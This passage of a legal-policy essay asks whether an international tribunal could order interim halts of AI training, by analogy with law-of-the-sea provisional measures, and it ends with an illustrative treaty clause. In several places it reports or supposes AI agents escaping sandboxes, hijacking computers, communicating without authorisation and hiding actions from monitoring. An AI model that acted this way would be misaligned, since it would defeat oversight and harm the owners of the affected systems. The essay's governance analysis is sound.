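Chan and colleagues worry that faster AI development would leave society less time to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, that people would lose the ability to oversee the systems, and that whoever controlled them could escape the usual checks on power. The loss of oversight is the most relevant to a halt in training, because it could begin before a system is released. A badly trained system might corrupt its successors or spread to computers that its developer does not control. They write that, at the extreme, the result could be the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. They describe all this as uncertain and give no probability.

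Other experts fall on both sides of them. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review that Bengio chaired for a large group of governments, concluded in February that existing systems lacked the capabilities for such a loss of control and recorded wide disagreement about later systems. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had long expected a gradual and manageable transition but by September saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

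Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and inspect their models and on whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong, so it is a mistake to treat the risk as a fixed number. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that careful operation works better for today's systems than it may for later ones.

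On this evidence, the second premise is reasonable if it means only that some training runs carry a risk worth taking seriously, but much weaker if it means that serious harm to everyone is likely. The disagreement is also deeper than in the tuna case. Both sides there accepted that the stock was depleted, whereas AI experts disagree about whether a comparable problem exists at all.

### Harm to everyone and harm to what nobody owns

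The first premise combines two ideas that do not both hold when the subject is AI. A coral bank on the high seas belongs to nobody, so its destruction may cause no state a loss of its own. But a disaster that killed people in every country would cause every state an irreparable loss.

A state facing that disaster would not need a special ground for provisional measures. If a treaty obliged its members not to impose such risks on one another, any member could ask a court to protect its own right to the others' compliance, as The Gambia did under the Genocide Convention, and could easily show irreparable prejudice. No such treaty duty exists today, and a new ground for provisional measures would not create one. The analogy with the marine environment is therefore weakest for the harm that leads people to draw it.

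The comparison with the sea works better for damage that is less than total. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports a warning from Amodei that within six to twelve months misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If that happened and the cost fell on 150 countries, most of them would lose a sum that the responsible state could in principle repay, so a court applying the rights ground might find no irreparable prejudice to any one of them. The damage to the internet as a whole could still be serious. Like the sea, the internet is something every country uses and one country can spoil for the rest, although companies and governments own its parts.

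A common-interest ground for AI would add most where the total harm is serious but each state's share of it is repairable. The environmental ground covers the same kind of harm, such as damage to a reef that would grow back in fifteen years. Judges would also not have to consider whose right was at stake.

Human oversight of AI could also be the shared interest. It fits the worries of Chan and colleagues more closely than the internet does, and its loss might be irreversible. But judges would find it hard to say how much oversight exists, or when a particular training run had seriously reduced it.

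### No baseline

Judges in marine cases can usually compare the sea's condition with an earlier one. In the tuna case, the Tribunal could use an undisputed decline and previously agreed catch limits, and even at the MOX plant the operator could measure its discharges.

The available figures on AI mostly measure activity. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. That shows how quickly people are handing over the work, but not that anyone is less safe, since a well-supervised company at 26 per cent could be safer than a careless one at 5. Similarly, the computing power used in a training run measures the size of the run, not what the model will do.

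OpenAI has come closer to measuring danger itself. After the July incident, it reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model responsible and found that severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents had become more frequent as the run went on. This rising rate is a little like a falling fish stock, because a judge could look at the trend without predicting the collapse. But OpenAI chose the measure, held the data and did the analysis after the event. There is also no agreed standard for what rate would be normal or serious.

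Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limits on how much capabilities may increase within a given period. Such a limit would resemble a catch limit, and a court could enforce it if states had already agreed on how to measure capabilities. Without that agreement, the judges would have to invent a baseline before applying it, which the Tribunal avoided in 1999.

### No Article 192

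The environmental ground is also backed by a duty in Article 192, so an interim order to protect the sea enforces something the respondent has already promised. International law has a few rules that could supply a similar duty for AI, but none fits well.

The general duty to prevent transboundary harm comes closest. In its climate opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice held that states must use all means at their disposal to prevent activities under their jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to the environment. A government that lets a company train a dangerous model on its territory arguably resembles one that lets a factory poison a shared river. But the opinion concerns the environment, and a hijacked computer network is not obviously part of the environment. A 1949 ruling by the Court is not limited in this way. It held Albania responsible for damage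 to British warships by mines in Albanian waters, because a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts that infringe other states' rights. That rule could cover AI agents attacking foreign systems from a data centre, at least once the government knew about them.

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities define risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm, which seems to fit AI well. However, the articles are not a binding treaty, they cover only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences, and they protect only places that another state controls. They leave out areas that no state controls, which the environmental ground was partly meant to protect.

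Even a clear breach of these rules would not by itself give the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over a state. The United States ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China has no such acceptance in force. Portugal's case over East Timor showed that the Court still needs a state's consent, however important the duty at issue.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires its members to ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But it generally excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, and so excludes most training. This exclusion does not apply to testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, which might include a test in which agents broke into other people's computers. Members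 do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. They settle disagreements about the convention's meaning by negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice, so no member can take another to court without the other's agreement.

Domestic law does not fill the gap either. Chan and colleagues find that current rules on mandatory reporting either cover companies' internal use of AI for research inadequately or do not specify what the companies should report. That leaves companies' promises, such as Anthropic's commitment in September to give outside evaluators lasting access and OpenAI's statement that it would do the same. In 1974 the International Court held France to its public statements about nuclear tests, but it did so because a state had made them, and a company's promise does not bind the country where it trains its models.

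An agreement on AI would therefore need its own duty before a power to order provisional measures could be useful. Provisional measures depend on a main case, and a main case needs a rule that the respondent may have broken. The third premise omits this step. Once states had written the duty, they might find that the ordinary ground for provisional measures, preserving the parties' rights, protected most of what they cared about, or they might prefer to give the emergency power to an agency like the Seabed Authority.

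### Whether to slow down

Even a well-drafted duty would need governments that wanted restraint, and lately the people building AI have wanted it more than governments have. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In the part of the letter included in thezvi's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories say there is a real risk that AI capabilities will grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

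In the letter, as quoted by Fortune (2026), the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted to be able to slow down, and did not ask for a halt. This is fairly close to the thinking behind provisional measures, which also gain time, but the signatories do not appear to have had judges in mind.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He proposed evaluators inside each company, then common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with other governments. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He did not want training to stop altogether, and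 he insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

OpenAI's pauses show that halting training is feasible. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's caution in August to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its next model might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI moved staff to safety work, accepted what it called significant cost and delays, and decided for itself when to start again. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

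The American government has been willing to hold back particular models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own after officials assessed its capabilities. Both measures concerned access to finished models, and President Trump has been hostile to slowing development itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him in November as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it".

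China's objection is different. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and shut the country out of global governance. That complaint has some force, since Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips while asking it to cooperate. A state that expects to be the usual respondent has little reason to accept a court's power to stop its laboratories. The same worry exists within countries, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed controls to slow every company except a favoured one.

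If AI does bring forward medical treatments, people in every country have an interest in faster progress as well as in safety. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A court deciding whether to stop a trawler weighs the reef against one fishing fleet's income, but a court deciding whether to stop AI training would have to weigh one common interest against another. This favours short halts that target a specific danger and makes a general pause much harder to justify as an interim order. Some politicians want a general pause, including the American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

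The United States and China are at least talking. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that a new dialogue would meet by November. After the two presidents met in China that month, the American treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The agreement concerns weapons, not training, and a state that wanted to enforce it would first have to prove what the two presidents had said.

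## What an interim halt on AI training would require

No treaty lets a court or agency halt AI training, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have published a draft of one, with a commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, and they want states to forbid anyone from building it until it is safe to do so.

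### The pause order in a draft treaty

The draft sets its limits in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a limit some models had already exceeded by 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Each member must also stop companies in its territory from breaking these rules.

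Article IV lets the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would administer the treaty, pause even an approved training run if monitoring "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until the agency considers it safe to continue. The clause requires no hearing and sets no standard of proof. The agency's head can also change the limits on training at once if delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approves it.

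The Council would start with two members, the United States and China. It would act by consensus, and either member could veto the agency's decisions. Article III makes no exception for a member whose own company is under scrutiny, so each country could veto a pause on its own companies' training runs, which are the runs most likely to need pausing.

Other members that suspect a breach can only complain. They notify the state concerned, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. If that does not resolve the matter, they can go to the Council, which can require closer monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. The commentary mentions the International Court of Justice, but the article gives no court a role.

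A deadlock in the Council could be dangerous because Article XII allows a member with credible evidence of a forbidden project to sabotage it, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy the data centre by military force. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines in the hope that states would wait for a ruling before attacking. States would be more likely to wait if a tribunal without vetoes could order a binding halt within days, but a government convinced that it faces extinction might not accept the tribunal's refusal to order one.

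### A dispute over a 90-day run

Suppose states A and B have joined a treaty that includes a tribunal and obliges each member to prevent AI training in its territory from causing serious harm abroad. No treaty imposes that duty today. A company in B starts a 90-day training run. One of the company's employees tells A's government that the agents in the run keep getting out of their sandbox, and A asks the tribunal to suspend the run until judgment.

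B could contest jurisdiction by calling the run military. The Convention lets states exclude disputes about military activities, and few governments would join an AI treaty without a similar exception. That exception could then protect a company that sold its models to both the army and the public. To prevent this, the treaty could limit the exception to runs that armed forces carry out themselves, and let the tribunal decide whether a run qualifies.

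A also has to avoid Argentina's mistake over Sea Lion. If A alleges that the company used smuggled chips, B can reply that the real dispute is about export controls. The claim about escaping agents avoids this problem because it does not depend on where the chips came from. A must also object to B before suing, because the Marshall Islands lost their nuclear cases for lack of an existing dispute. The draft treaty's limits of 36 hours and five days would suit that exchange well.

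Standing should be easier to establish. A has suffered no injury, but the treaty can state that each member owes the duty to all the others and that any of them may sue, a point The Gambia had to argue in court.

The tribunal's interim power might cover only the parties' rights, or it might also have a common-interest ground modelled on Article 290. The choice between these wordings first matters when the judges ask what they are protecting. Even then, A can succeed under either wording if its evidence suggests that the model could permanently escape human control, because no judgment could repair the loss.

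Suppose the most likely harm is milder, and the agents do $100 billion of damage to computers in 150 countries before engineers remove them. The average loss per country would be about $670 million, which B could repay, so A's request would probably fail under a rights-only clause. Under a clause modelled on Article 290, the judges could consider the whole $100 billion and would only have to find the harm serious.

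### Getting an order before the run ends

Final judgment would come long after the 90 days, so B could not argue that the tribunal should wait for it. B's better argument is that a finished model is only a file, which the company can lock away until the tribunal rules. That argument fails if the agents are already attacking other people's computers during training.

The greater difficulty is the time the tribunal would need to act. The table shows how long the Tribunal in Hamburg, or its Seabed Disputes Chamber, took in five cases, and how much of the training run would remain if A filed its request on the run's first day.

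| Case | Request | Order | Days taken | Days left in a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern bluefin tuna | 30 July 1999 | 27 August 1999 | 28 | 62 |
| MOX plant | 9 November 2001 | 3 December 2001 | 24 | 66 |
| Straits of Johor | 5 September 2003 | 8 October 2003 | 33 | 57 |
| Seabed contractors | 5 June 2026 | 18 July 2026 | 43 | 47 |
| Sea Lion | 13 October 2026 | 28 November 2026 | 46 | 44 |

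These figures understate how long A would wait for an order. A would not learn of the problem immediately, and Article 290(5) adds two weeks in which the parties try to agree on a court. Argentina waited 61 days from its first notice to the United Kingdom until the refusal. At that pace, A would get its order with 29 days of training left, even if it had sent its notice on the first day of training.

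Most of the delay comes before the hearing. According to ABC Color's *El TIDM rechaza las medidas cautelares pedidas por Argentina* (2026), the Sea Lion hearing began four weeks after the request, and the order came 17 days after the hearing ended. The seabed cases followed almost the same timetable, with a hearing on 2 and 3 July, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report. Faster orders are possible. The MOX arbitrators needed only eight days in 2003, although they already knew the case. In LaGrand, about a day after Germany asked, the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to delay an execution, without holding a hearing. Arizona executed the man anyway. A court acting under Article 290(3) could not follow that procedure, because it must first give both sides a chance to be heard.

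A late order might still be useful. If the risk is the same on every day of the run, 49 per cent of the total risk remains on day 46. If the daily risk rises in proportion to the training already done, because the model becomes more capable, about 74 per cent remains.

The court's president could cover part of the gap with a holding direction. The President of the Seabed Disputes Chamber issued one on the day NORI asked, but NORI did not ask until 24 days after it had sued. A should therefore ask when it files. But under the Tribunal's rules, the president only "calls upon" the parties to act so that a later order can have its effect. A company close to finishing a valuable model might persuade B to risk ignoring the direction. An AI treaty would do better to let the president order a binding pause of a few days.

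An interim halt would be less drastic than it sounds, because developers regularly save copies of a model in training, known as checkpoints, so that they can resume after a hardware fault. A checkpoint does not deteriorate during a halt, whereas Ghana's oil wells could corrode while they stood idle.

### The collider cases

Courts have already dealt with applicants who predicted the end of the world. Before CERN, the European physics laboratory, started the Large Hadron Collider in September 2008, a few critics feared that its high-energy particle collisions would create black holes that could swallow the Earth.

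Some of them, including the German biochemist Otto Rössler, asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop the launch. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported that the court refused but still had to decide whether the experiment violated the right to life. A suit was also pending in the United States, and a week before the launch Physics Today's *Courts weigh subatomic doomsday claims against CERN* (2008) confirmed that neither court would delay it. Science 2.0's *Stop CERN Euro Court Action Slips and Slides Forward*, a blog post quoting the applicants' spokesman, says that the European court gave no reasons. We can therefore learn little from its refusal about what an applicant has to prove.

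A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, wanted her government to press the laboratory to limit the Large Hadron Collider to energies that older machines had already reached. She thought that in the worst case the collider would destroy the planet in less than five years. The lower courts refused an interim order, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up her complaint on 18 February 2010 (BVerfG 2010).

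She lost even though the standard was generous to her. The judges held that the graver the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and that an apocalyptic outcome must be practically ruled out. The state has to take precautions if scientists are discussing an intelligible route to catastrophe, or if experts cannot wholly exclude one. But the warning must be coherent and engage with the evidence against it, and others must be able to test the supposed chain of causes independently. The size of the feared disaster does not excuse a gap in the reasoning, since otherwise anyone could stop a research project by inventing a catastrophe. A news report, *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), quotes the court's conclusion that she was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about".

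This is German constitutional law and would not bind an international tribunal, but it shows that judges can demand testable evidence and still apply a lower threshold for irreversible harm.

A would do better under this test than the woman from Zurich. Most physicists rejected the premises of her scenario, and cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions in the atmosphere for as long as the Earth has existed. AI has no such reassuring history, and some of its leading researchers have described in print how developers might lose control. But A has to show that this particular run is dangerous, so their general warnings would not be enough, nor would the bare argument that large runs are risky. The employee's account of the escapes would help, because experts could check it against the company's logs.

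The German decision would help A less on the question of who assesses the science. The judges said that courts cannot settle a scientific controversy, and that the government may rely on well-established knowledge once it has considered all the defensible views. If an international tribunal were equally deferential, B could defeat the request with a careful report from its own ministry. Such deference is reasonable when a government weighs risks to its own citizens, but harder to justify when it weighs a risk to foreigners against the success of a domestic company.

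*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), a law review article that foresaw similar suits over "artificially intelligent machines", describes how judges without expertise in physics can test such a report. They can examine whether the theory behind the safety case may be defective, whether the scientific work was faulty, and whether credulity, neglect or bias influenced the people who vouched for it. Johnson also notes that every likely expert has a personal stake, either in a scientific career or in survival.

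Judges have not always asked so many questions. According to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*, a higher administrative court in Münster relied on CERN's own safety reports from 2003 and 2008 when it rejected a German citizen's claim. In the AI case, the tribunal could ask whether outsiders had tested the company's sandbox, how many alarms its staff had received, and who had decided to continue. Asking OpenAI these questions would have uncovered the signs its staff missed before the Hugging Face break-in.

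### Choosing a measure and binding the company

Even if A proves its case, a full suspension until judgment may be too much. Suspending a 90-day run would amount to final victory for A, because the model would be obsolete by the time of the judgment. The judges could instead order the company to preserve its logs and admit independent experts. They could require it to disconnect the training computers from the internet, or to pause at the next checkpoint while the experts examined the sandbox. Disconnection best suits a case where agents are getting out of the sandbox. If the company says its training tasks need a live connection, the experts can advise on whether they do.

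The measure also has to cover use of the latest checkpoint, or the company could stop the training run and still use the unfinished model in its own research.

The company is not a party to the case, so the order would bind only B. In LaGrand, the American government passed the Court's order on to the governor of Arizona without comment, and in 2001 the Court held that this was not enough, because the United States had not taken all the measures at its disposal. B likewise could not just forward the order to the company. But if B's ministers had no legal power to stop a training run, they might only be able to ask the company to stop. The treaty would have to require its members to pass the necessary laws in advance.

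B must also be the right state to sue. Calamia (2010) reports in *Judge* that an American critic of the collider lost his appeal in 2010 partly because the United States did not control the machine. A country whose investors only finance a training run could likewise argue that it does not control the run.

Domestic courts can bind companies directly. Fakti.bg's *Argentina's request to halt Sea Lion rejected* reports that the day before the Tribunal's refusal, a federal judge in Río Grande, Argentina, ordered the two oil companies not to proceed with the project. A's courts could try a similar order against B's company, but it would have little force unless the company had assets or customers in A. It would be more effective for the treaty to make the tribunal's orders enforceable in B's own courts, as the Convention does for decisions of the Seabed Disputes Chamber.

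### Objections to the power

A might request a halt to benefit its own AI companies. Governments already accuse one another of using courts this way. ABC Color reports that the United Kingdom accused Argentina of using the Convention and the Tribunal as tools for its own cause. One possible remedy comes from the tuna case, where the Tribunal capped the applicants' catches as well as Japan's. If A had to accept the same limits on comparable training at home, it would gain much less from a weak request. This would not deter a state with no AI industry, which might be acting for an ally. The requirement of testable evidence would have to stop such a request.

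Both sides will also have secrets. A may not want to reveal how it knows about the escapes, and B will fear that A's experts want to copy the model. In 1949 the International Court accepted Britain's refusal to produce naval orders in its case against Albania, and did not hold the refusal against Britain. If a tribunal were that lenient with B, it might never see the logs. The draft treaty sensibly lets inspectors examine code and data on site but forbids them to take any away. However, it also requires the agency to share everything it learns with the American and Chinese governments, which companies in either country could reasonably object to. Experts who answered only to the tribunal would be safer. They could give both sides their conclusions, with enough of the reasoning for B to reply, and keep the technical details confidential.

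Delay costs money as well. If the company rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a pause costs $4.8 million a day, or about $220 million over 46 days. If the possible loss from continuing is $100 billion, the formula for minimising expected loss would favour a halt whenever the probability of that loss is above roughly 0.2 per cent. The cost of idle chips would therefore hardly ever be enough to justify refusing a halt. The calculation leaves out losses that are harder to price, such as delayed medical benefits and a lost lead over rivals. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so a 46-day halt would use up a quarter of that lead.

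In English law, a litigant who wants an interim injunction usually has to promise to cover the other side's losses if the injunction turns out to be unjustified. If the same rule applied here, most small states could not afford to use the procedure. A better rule would make A pay only if it had misled the tribunal.

The most powerful states may refuse to join. An order against B does not stop a laboratory in a country outside the treaty, and may help it overtake B's. Seabed mining has the same problem, because the United States is promoting it from outside the Convention. Outsiders do face some pressure. In *Mining without rules*, Braw (2026) questions whether insurers and foreign companies will take part in mining under an American licence. Members can also ask a court for advice without the outsider's consent. Before the Seabed Authority's July session, Global Times' *ISA moves to challenge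 US, curb mining race* reported that the Authority's Assembly would consider seeking an advisory opinion on what non-members' activities mean for the Authority. For AI, the draft treaty would rely on its members refusing to sell chips to outsiders. That might work, but only if the United States and China both joined.

Training can also move to another country. Nauru and Tonga sponsor the two seabed contractors, as Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority* explains, but their parent company could turn to the United States without moving any equipment. An AI company could copy its latest checkpoint to a data centre abroad and resume there, provided it could find enough chips. If a company in one country had an employee in a second who operated chips in a third, the commentary to the draft treaty would hold each of the three states responsible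 for its part. A tribunal could order B to prevent the transfer, but if B acted too late and the new host were outside the treaty, A would have to start again with diplomacy.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any treaty or official proposal. It assumes that the treaty it would be added to already contains a duty to prevent dangerous training and gives the tribunal jurisdiction over disputes about that duty.

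> 1. If the Tribunal considers that it has prima facie jurisdiction over a dispute before it, it may prescribe any provisional measures it considers appropriate to preserve the parties' respective rights, or to prevent serious harm to shared computer networks or to human control of AI systems.
> 2. A party to the dispute may request measures even if the harm would not prejudice its own rights.
> 3. The request must explain, with evidence that independent experts can test, how the training run in question could cause the harm. The graver and less reversible the harm, the lower the likelihood of harm the Tribunal shall require.
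> 4. Within 72 hours of a request, and after inviting the other party to respond, the President may order a pause in specified activities for up to 14 days.
> 5. The Tribunal's measures expire after 30 days unless it renews them. The Tribunal may apply them to comparable activities of the requesting party.
> 6. Each Party shall ensure that its law enables it to carry out measures against any person under its jurisdiction or control, and shall prevent the transfer of a model or its training to evade them.

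Paragraph 1 closely follows Article 290, including the "or" between the two grounds and the threshold of "serious" harm. The clause names two shared interests because a phrase such as "the safety of humanity" would cover almost any complaint about AI. Damage to computer networks is fairly easy to measure. "Human control" matters more but is much vaguer, so the treaty would need an annex of indicators, which could include how often agents communicate without permission.

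The words "whether or not the harm would prejudice a right of its own" are meant to prevent a repeat of the Ghana case, where the chamber made every measure depend on a risk to the parties' rights.

Paragraph 3 adapts the German collider decision. Its phrase "the training run in question" stops an applicant from relying on general fears about AI, and "independent experts can test" rules out predictions that nobody can check. The second sentence lowers the required likelihood for the gravest harms, but only for requests that meet the requirements of the first sentence.

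In paragraph 4, "inviting the other party to respond" preserves the right to be heard, though B might have to answer in writing over a weekend. "Specified activities" avoids the confusion that followed the broad direction in NORI's case. The pause gives the full tribunal 14 days to reach a decision, less time than it took in any of the five cases in the table. The treaty would have to provide for a small panel of judges and experts on call.

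Paragraph 5 limits the halt to 30 days, so A must return with better evidence if it wants a longer one. The phrase "comparable activities of the requesting party" also exposes A to the restrictions it wants for B.

Paragraph 6 deals with the company. "Ensure that its law enables it" means that B must give its ministers, in advance, the power to stop a training run. "Jurisdiction or control" covers a data centre that B's government runs abroad, as well as private ones at home.
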